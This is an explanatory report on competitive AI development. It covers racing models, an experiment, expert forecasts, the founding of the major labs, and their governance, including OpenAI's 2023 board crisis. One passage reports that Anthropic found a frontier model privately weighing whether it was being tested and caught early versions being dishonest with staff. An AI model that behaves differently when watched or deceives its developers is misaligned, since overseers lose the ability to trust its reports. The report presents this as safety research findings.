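When every capability is public, extra teams add danger because they narrow the gap between the two most capable teams. That gap averages μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, which here is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The paper finds an exception when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

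More information can make the race more dangerous, which surprised the authors. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, sets its precautions for an average race, and two such teams are completely safe in this example. Once teams can see how close the race is, the leader cuts its precautions whenever a rival is just behind. Frontier developers are nearest to the table's last column, since they publish benchmark results within hours of a launch.

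Secrecy isn't an obvious remedy, though. Armstrong and colleagues concede that it can hinder trust, and the teams in their model choose only once. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain when two firms continually adjust their speed, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

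### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources, such as staff and chips, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk that it ends in catastrophe ("doom") once somebody has built it.

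In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms means that a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Each firm can expect to gain from AGI as long as the number of firms stays below a critical level. Above that level, each firm expects AGI to leave it worse off on average, counting both its chance of winning and the danger, but it still races.

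An example with invented numbers shows how racing can be rational even for firms that fear a disaster. Five equal firms compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner. There is a 30% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, in which case each firm loses 50. If there is no catastrophe, each firm has a one in five chance of the prize, so on average it gets 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50, or −1. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the other four continue gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the catastrophe, so it gets −15 on average if the risk stays the same. It would be better off dropping out only if doing so cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to below 2%. With only two firms, each would expect to gain 20 from racing, which is better than if nobody built AGI.

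Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit the firms whether they were in the market or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." In the same article, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company can therefore sincerely lobby for a limit while racing as fast as it can. In the example, each of the five firms would vote for a ban but continue its work if the vote failed.

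Limits on resources, such as restrictions on chips, look less promising in the model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, those with plenty of resources can pursue safety as well as speed, so a restriction would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. When there are many, extra resources make doom more likely, so a restriction reduces the risk. A government would need to know which case applies. That depends on how much firms value winning and how much they fear a disaster, neither of which it can observe directly.

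Polborn, one of the three authors, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes the race less reckless. In the model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but the player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. When there are many players, loosening restrictions slightly adds little to a player's chance of winning. The gain is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players, so this factor is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

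Polborn's result holds only if the prize is small compared with the disaster. His equilibrium condition implies that three competitors are worse than two if the player that most wants to win values winning more than it fears the catastrophe. The two papers contradict each other because they make different assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed stock of resources among the firms, while in Polborn's model the only downside of restraint is a weaker product. Polborn agrees that a single developer would be more careful than two. But the case for merging five frontier developers into three depends on which assumptions are closer to the truth, and no one has tested that.

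Polborn also finds that if even a small technical advantage is almost certain to decide who wins, every player drops all its restrictions, however little it values winning compared with avoiding the disaster. When a small advantage is less decisive, the most reckless player's preferences alone determine how much restraint the group can sustain. The others have to match that player or fall behind, and being more careful does nothing to lower the risk.

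### What people did in an experimental race

These results all come from mathematics, not from observing people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed people in a simple race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. After each round, each player could see both players' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

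The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of play money, and players who tied shared the prize. Both players also earned small amounts each round. Each got 1 unit if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

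A player who had chosen Unsafe and then won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

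Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected a separate test of people's appetite for risk to predict who would play Unsafe, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later because their model predicted a larger contrast at low risk. Participants chose Unsafe often in all three groups. After the researchers controlled for how the race unfolded, neither the 60% nor the 90% group differed significantly from the 10% group.

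The rules of the game may partly explain why the 90% maximum deterred so few people. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player can win the whole prize by half a step. The chance of a setback is only 10% even in the riskiest group, so the player gets about 99 units on average. Playing Unsafe occasionally is nearly always worthwhile because such a small lead wins such a large prize, but commercial races are seldom this extreme.

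After the hypotheses failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it (p = 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large). People who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

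The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates don't show that those in the lead were more careful, and if anything suggest they were less careful.

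These analyses were exploratory, so they are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The researchers also caution that the links between one round and the next aren't necessarily causal, since each choice reflects the whole history of the race. Their model of how strategies spread through a population reproduced the differences between the three groups. But they chose the model's strategies after seeing the results, and it fitted best when players' choices were highly random.

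Two features of the experiment's design limit what it can show about AI developers. Everybody had a rival, so it can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. And a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. When an AI model causes damage, much of it falls on others, which ought to make risks more tempting. The models of shared catastrophe deal with that kind of harm, but the experiment didn't include it. The experiment does offer some evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness even when they alone bear the harm from their own. The copying also fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player has no reason to care what the other did.

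Expert opinion is the other evidence on how serious the problem is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over several rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that competition between AI developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions in place, their average estimate was 10% or less. These estimates are beliefs, not measurements, and many of the experts will have known the arguments above, so their answers are not independent support for the models.

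### How well the models fit real companies

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, but real precautions slow development by widely varying amounts. Some, like Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos Preview, also improve the product and may slow development very little, while a long trial with human experts slows it much more.

Suppose that precautions slow a team down only half as much, so that its score is *c* − 0.5*s*. The runner-up then has to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/(0.5*e*). With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If precautions slow a team down only a fifth as much, the leader can maintain complete safety. Cheaper and faster tests therefore help in the same way as a longer lead, except that all the competitors can have them at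 once.

The models also assume that most of the prize goes to whoever arrives first. The AI market of 2026 has not worked that way. Leads have been short, and Anthropic kept growing fast even when OpenAI arguably had the better product. AGI could be different. RAND describes a disagreement over whether rivals would erode an early lead through investment and imitation, as with earlier technologies, or whether AGI would let the leader entrench itself permanently. How hard companies race depends on which outcome their executives expect. A plan to have AI models build their own successors makes the most sense to someone who expects an early lead to grow.

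*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model of Armstrong and colleagues hurts every team equally. That is reasonable for a catastrophe that ends civilisation, but in a smaller accident the company responsible suffers most, and its competitors may even gain customers. If a disaster hurt only the team that caused it, the runner-up would have less reason to overtake, since it could safely stay behind. With the earlier lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.4, the leader could then keep a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. This assumes the runner-up gains no more from the leader's failure than from its success. So the models apply least to harms like a client's deleted records and most to the rare catastrophes that customers and courts also do little to prevent.

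Armstrong and colleagues, like Polborn, also assume that all competitors agree about how dangerous the technology is, but frontier developers clearly disagree. A company that thinks the danger is slight will behave like one that cares little about a disaster, and the rest will have to keep up. The most optimistic developer can then set the pace, even if others judge the danger more accurately.

### Talk of a race

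Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about AI development as a race can help create one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite the paper for the point that such talk may undermine cooperation on responsible development.

Whether the warning is right depends on which game the companies are playing. Talk makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because each company launches early whatever it expects of the other. In the stag hunt, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With the payoffs used earlier (3 if both test, 2.5 for launching early against a careful rival, 2 if both launch early and 1 for being the only one to test), a company should test if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. A company that puts the chance at 70% will test, but if a year of speeches about winning the race lowers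 its estimate to 60%, it will launch early. Its rival, seeing this, has good reason to launch early too, which will make the speeches look accurate.

Talk of a race can also make companies mind losing more. An executive who often hears that a rival's victory would be a calamity may come to believe it, which means a higher *e* in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If *e* rises from 0.4 to 1 while the leader stays 0.2 ahead, the lowest possible chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80% without any change in anyone's technology.

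## Why were DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence founded, and what did they do to the race?

The models of racing take the number of competitors as given, but several of today's competitors exist because someone was worried about the others. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all thought advanced AI could be very dangerous and decided to build it.

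### DeepMind and the sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to develop general AI. In an interview a year later, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Hassabis has said he sold it so that he could spend his time on research instead of raising money. The founders also asked Google for an ethics board, one of several attempts to protect a laboratory's aims through its structure.

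Google could fund research on a scale no start-up could match. Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, estimated in an email that DeepMind's running costs for 2016 were about $250 million, excluding computing power, while its parent made a profit of about $20 billion. DeepMind now had the backing of one of the world's richest companies, which alarmed other people who, like its founders, worried about AI. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons OpenAI was founded.

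### OpenAI and the wish not to leave AI to Google

OpenAI's founding is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, one of its founders, later sued it and the court released their emails. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as writing that, in that case, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

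Altman's argument covers whether AI will be built and who will build it, but not when. Even if nobody can prevent a technology, another well-funded laboratory may make it arrive sooner, which matters if safety research needs the extra years.

Altman took safety seriously in these emails, calling it "a first-class requirement" and promising to support regulation. But he advised Musk to delay a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, because he expected more people to support it then. Musk's main concern was control. He later told an interviewer that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not taken AI safety seriously enough, and he feared that Hassabis might end up with something like a dictatorship.

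OpenAI raised the cost of competing before it had published anything. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed announcing $1 billion. Fortune (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's account, Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million. Together, these donations were about half of what Karpathy thought DeepMind spent in one year.

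OpenAI had hoped to be a neutral research group, but its founders were also competing with DeepMind on pay from the start. On the day of the launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 each, and the day after the launch it added $100,000. Two months later Musk told Brockman to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind."

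In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head, replied to his colleagues that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime. In January 2018 Karpathy wrote that he thought OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that it might be "making things worse" by publishing its work, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale.

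The founders responded by looking for more money rather than competing less. Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and left the board in February 2018. That December he told Brockman and Sutskever that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 because, according to its draft announcement, it could not raise enough as a non-profit. The quarrel over how to compete with Google eventually produced another competitor when Musk started xAI, the company behind Grok, in 2023.

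### The promise to stop and assist

In April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. In it, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

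The promise addresses a real problem. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be only as careful as it can without being overtaken by the runner-up, and that limit depends on how much the runner-up minds losing. If the runner-up would gladly help the leader win, the leader can take every precaution. The promise works only if the leader believes it before deciding how much to test.

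The wording of OpenAI's promise gives the company little reason to slow down. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, whether it is careful enough and how close it is to success. Someone who thinks AGI is still five years away would not see the typical trigger as met, however good the rival's models were. The promise also applies only when another project is ahead, so it does not require OpenAI to slow down when OpenAI leads. If three companies have roughly equal models, as in the autumn of 2026, each can reasonably deny that another is about to reach AGI first.

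OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. It came closest in November 2023, when its directors dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger, which Anthropic declined. The directors did not publicly cite the Charter as their reason.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise still holds. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the new company would publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, counted the promise among the commitments that survived, but a duty to publish the promise is weaker than a duty to keep it. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles, in which it noted that it had become a much larger force in the world. According to index.vn, these principles no longer mention stepping aside for another project. OpenAI has not announced that it is withdrawing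 the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

### Anthropic's break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI, including work on GPT-3, the language model that first showed how much scaling up could improve performance. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with six others, including his sister Daniela.

Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the departure from OpenAI came from a disagreement over how to commercialise AI, and over whether the people in charge could be trusted to do it carefully. He rejected two common explanations, that it was a protest against OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or against selling AI at all, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He saw little use in arguing with someone else's vision when he could carry out his own.

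Other accounts differ mostly in emphasis. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes alarm among Amodei's group at how quickly OpenAI was moving to sell access to GPT-3. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives more space to personal conflict with Altman and Brockman. These explanations are compatible, because people who think a technology could cause a catastrophe have good reason to care whether they trust the people leading its development.

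The reason for the disagreement matters to the race, because OpenAI might have kept the group by adopting particular precautions if the dispute was about those, but no safety policy would have been enough if it was about trust. The OpenAI emails suggest that trust is often the harder problem. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, but that the structure Musk was proposing could make Musk the dictator. In the same message they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

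### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to sell nothing

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, then regretted it, and left OpenAI in May 2024. That June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability in almost every field.

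Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had no customers to lose to a faster rival and no quarterly sales to protect, which was meant to remove the pressure that a launch calendar puts on testing. SSI stayed out of the commercial race but still joined the race to superintelligence. It planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, according to the website text that Fortune (2025) quotes.

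A columnist at The Information argued that anyone funding SSI should think of the money as a donation, because its founders showed so little interest in revenue. Investors gave it $1 billion within four months anyway. Gross left for Meta in 2025. That November, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the plan might change, partly because development could take a long time and partly because he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI.

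In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026), the dominant maker of AI chips, announced an investment that would help SSI increase its computing power tenfold. The announcement still described SSI as having "one goal and one product". A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were pressing for a product and that a first model might be near. By October, SSI's reported funding had reached $8 billion, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

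SSI had kept to its plan for more than two years, but it still needed outside money. Investors who gave $8 billion to a company with no sales will eventually want either a superintelligence or something else they can sell. SSI publishes almost nothing, and NVIDIA described its own look at the research as "rare access", so outsiders cannot check whether safety has stayed ahead of capability.

### The argument for being at the frontier

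All four companies rely on some version of the claim that careful people should build the most capable AI themselves. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge" to influence what AGI does to society, because safety advocacy and policy work alone would not be enough. Anthropic gave the fullest version in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*.

In the essay, Anthropic expects AI to keep improving quickly because developers can keep adding computing power. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and Anthropic thinks finding out will mostly take experiments. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models, and some safety methods work only on models capable enough to criticise their own answers. Safety researchers therefore need the largest models, which are so expensive that paying for them requires running a company.

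Anthropic does not assume that the research will succeed. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods are nearly enough. In an intermediate one, safety is achievable but takes a great deal of work. In the pessimistic scenario, it can't be achieved in time, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and warn governments and others so that they could stop dangerous development. Anthropic also concedes in the essay that safety research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

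Besides doing research, Anthropic's leaders hope to influence their rivals. If a successful developer tests its models thoroughly, customers, staff and governments may expect the same from the others. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Lawmakers also listen to a company with a leading model, and it can tell them from experience which rules are practical. Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *AI #197*, listed five things that AI legislation should include. Politicians are more likely to read such a list if its author runs one of the companies that the legislation would regulate.

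The research argument has held up fairly well. Anthropic measured the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, a model nobody else had, and found that it privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic's staff were also using early versions for real work, which is how the company caught them being dishonest. An outside group with a small model would probably not have found either behavior.

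It is less clear that safety researchers needed a new company to get such access. They could have worked at an existing one or negotiated access to its models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for rivals to cooperate, including joint testing and sharing computing power for safety work, and cites an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. Researchers can also download open models that are close to the frontier and study them without having to build their own. Neither option was nearly as good in 2021. By far the strongest reason for safety researchers to want their own company is that an existing one can cut off their access or fire them if it dislikes their findings.

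### What each new competitor added

Critics reply that each founding made the danger worse by adding a competitor, attracting money and leaving less time to solve the safety problems. The emails support part of this. OpenAI's arrival raised researchers' pay within a day, and its founders spent the next three years looking for funding closer to Google's. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in 2021, and by October 2026 it had raised more than a thousand times as much. *Supremacy* (2024), Parmy Olson's history of the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI, traces how both laboratories began with idealistic aims and came to depend on Google and Microsoft.

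Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, SSI and Thinking Machines Lab, whose founder, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer. Singh reports that 29 research-led AI start-ups founded over two years have raised a total of $23 billion. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers makes it harder to put safety first, although Anthropic's founders had hoped to show the opposite.

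Anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leaders can use the founders' argument to justify starting one more careful developer, and they may be wrong about how careful they will be. The people most confident in their own judgement are also the most likely to start a company. Musk used the argument against Google, then Brockman and Sutskever were uneasy about Musk, and Amodei and later Sutskever left Altman. If each was right about the people he distrusted, at least some of these foundings put the wrong person in charge of a laboratory.

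Whether a more careful new company reduces the risk of catastrophe depends partly on how it affects the other developers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the existing developers would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe. The newcomer would bring a 10% chance if it reached AGI first, and it has a 25% chance of doing so. If its arrival changes nothing else, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. If the added competition raises the others' risk to 25%, the overall risk rises to about 21%, which is worse than if the newcomer had never been founded. If the others instead copy its precautions and their risk falls to 16%, the overall risk falls to 14.5%.

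In that last case, more than half of the improvement comes from what the rivals do. A careful company that probably won't win therefore has to be judged mainly by its effect on the others. Fixing the newcomer's own risk at 10% is also optimistic, because a company may have to give up some of its caution to keep up with its rivals and stay at the frontier.

Critics can't assume that AI would have come much later without these companies. Google was already spending heavily on AI in 2015, and in 2017 its researchers published the design behind today's language models. Chips were improving quickly for everyone. But Google had much less reason to hurry products to market while nobody threatened its search business, so without OpenAI, research might well have been similar and releases slower.

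### Evidence that could decide

The founders' case would be stronger if rivals copied safety practices that they would not otherwise have adopted. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. This order fits a race to the top, but the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them might have published frameworks anyway. A rival could also adopt a similar policy without being willing to stop development.

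Embedded evaluators are a more direct case. They are outside assessors who work within a developer and have access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By December, OpenAI had announced that it would allow "at least some form" of them, in Mowshowitz's words. OpenAI publicly responded to a rival's specific step within weeks, although how much the evaluators will be able to see matters more than the announcement.

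Safety research that other developers adopt can also speed up the race. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. Every major developer now uses some form of this method. It made language models more polite and less likely to help with crimes, but it also turned them into assistants that people would pay for. The method is therefore evidence both for the founders, because other developers copied a safety practice, and for their critics, because it brought in customers and capital.

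Critics need evidence that a careful developer's releases made others release sooner or test less. Anthropic's early conduct suggests the opposite. According to *Core Views*, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude within four months, in March 2023, explaining that the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. So Anthropic didn't start that round of releases, but holding Claude back didn't prevent it either.

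By November 2026 the companies were releasing flagship models close together. Zvi Mowshowitz covered Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in one weekly issue, *AI #195*. Close dates don't show that one launch caused the other, because a model takes months to train, but the last weeks of testing are easier to shorten in response to a rival. Better evidence would be records showing that a developer moved a planned launch earlier after a rival's announcement, and which tests it dropped. The critics would have a strong case if Anthropic's launches had regularly led OpenAI or Google to cut tests in this way, and Anthropic's founders would have one if those companies had instead added tests after reading its system cards.

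Companies keep records of this kind but rarely publish them. The emails about OpenAI's founding came out only because Musk sued, and no comparable collection is public for the founding of Anthropic or SSI.

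## Did unusual ownership and boards hold against commercial pressure?

The founders of these companies expected investors to want releases sooner than was safe, and most of them tried to limit investors' power in advance. They wrote ethics boards, profit caps, trusts and special shares into contracts and charters. Each gives somebody a legal right, such as the right to dismiss a chief executive, but how well that right works depends on what everyone else can do once it is used.

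### DeepMind's bid for independence

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board, which was meant to keep the most dangerous technology out of a single company's control. According to a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine, an agreement between the two companies gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. That power would have applied only once AGI existed, and the agreement gave the board no say over ordinary products before then. Google never published the members' names. The one known meeting of outside advisers took place in 2015 at Elon Musk's company SpaceX, a few months before he helped found OpenAI.

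DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to gain more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had asked for a legal structure like those non-profits use, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring and left ethical oversight of DeepMind's work to a review council made up mostly of Google executives.

Google risked little by refusing DeepMind independence, because it owned the shares and paid the bills. DeepMind's parent waived a debt of about £1.1 billion, according to DeepMind's 2019 accounts. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left the computers and code behind. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both. The merger gave him more influence inside Google but ended the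 prospect of a laboratory outside its control.

### OpenAI's cap and its non-profit board

In 2019 OpenAI's founders added a for-profit arm but left the existing non-profit in control. The non-profit's directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive. They could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licence to its technology would stop covering new systems.

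The new arm also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. Somebody who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Below that limit, investors wanted more profit as much as any other shareholder did, so the cap did nothing to make a hasty launch less attractive.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman on a video call. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

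On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return, and an OpenAI executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

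By the end of Monday more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part. On Tuesday night the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

Altman owned no OpenAI shares, and the investors had no vote on his dismissal. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes its reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff, who held valuable equity. Employees had been about to sell some of that equity to investors at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sale could go ahead if Altman returned, but the shares might be worth very little if he stayed away and colleagues left.

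Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. Microsoft promised to match their pay, and it already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers. Employees therefore risked almost nothing by signing, while those who refused might have been left in a nearly empty company. The directors still had every legal power they had held on Friday, but the company they controlled could have lost nearly all its staff within a week.

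Money probably doesn't explain the whole outcome. Many employees admired Altman, and the directors gave them almost no reason to change their minds. Even Shear reportedly asked the board for evidence against Altman. If the board had published a detailed case for firing Altman on the first day, it might have kept enough people to survive, though it would have faced the same offer from Microsoft.

### What the directors said, then and later

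The only reason the directors gave publicly on the day they removed Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said made it harder for them to do their job. They did not accuse him of releasing a dangerous product. Shear wrote during the crisis that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the memo's material came from Murati.

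The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024 in place of the full report, the firm found that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require it. The accounts still overlap, because directors who can't rely on what they are told about safety tests can't oversee them, even if no particular model worries them. But the crisis is poor evidence that a board tried to stop a dangerous release and lost, and much better evidence about whether the directors could use their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, for any reason that the staff and Microsoft rejected.

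### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

Investors then asked OpenAI to adopt a more conventional structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could demand their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut $10 billion from its investment in the next funding round if the change was not complete by the end of 2025. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would hold shares but no longer have control.

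The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, could challenge this in court. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap on investors' returns. It gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation's safety committee kept the power to halt a release, and directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when considering safety and security.

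The investors got unlimited returns, but the Foundation kept control. The independence of that control is doubtful because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. The agreement may not be permanent either. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it if the structure made it harder to sell shares at a good price.

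Musk argued in his lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. In May 2026 a jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The restructuring stood, but the verdict did not settle whether anyone had broken a promise to him. A lawsuit is therefore a weak way for a founder or donor to enforce a mission years later, because the deadline to sue can pass before a court considers the promise. The attorneys general, by contrast, changed OpenAI's plan because they acted while OpenAI still needed their consent.

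### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Delaware law requires the directors of public benefit corporations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic lists all three on the cover of its prospectus. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

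The law doesn't say how much weight directors must give to each. A director who made an informed decision, with no personal stake in it, is legally protected unless no sensible person could have approved it. Delaying a release for six more weeks of testing would easily meet that standard, and so would releasing at once to keep up with a rival. Directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom to make such choices, so the legal form mostly adds protection for a board that gives up a large and obvious profit.

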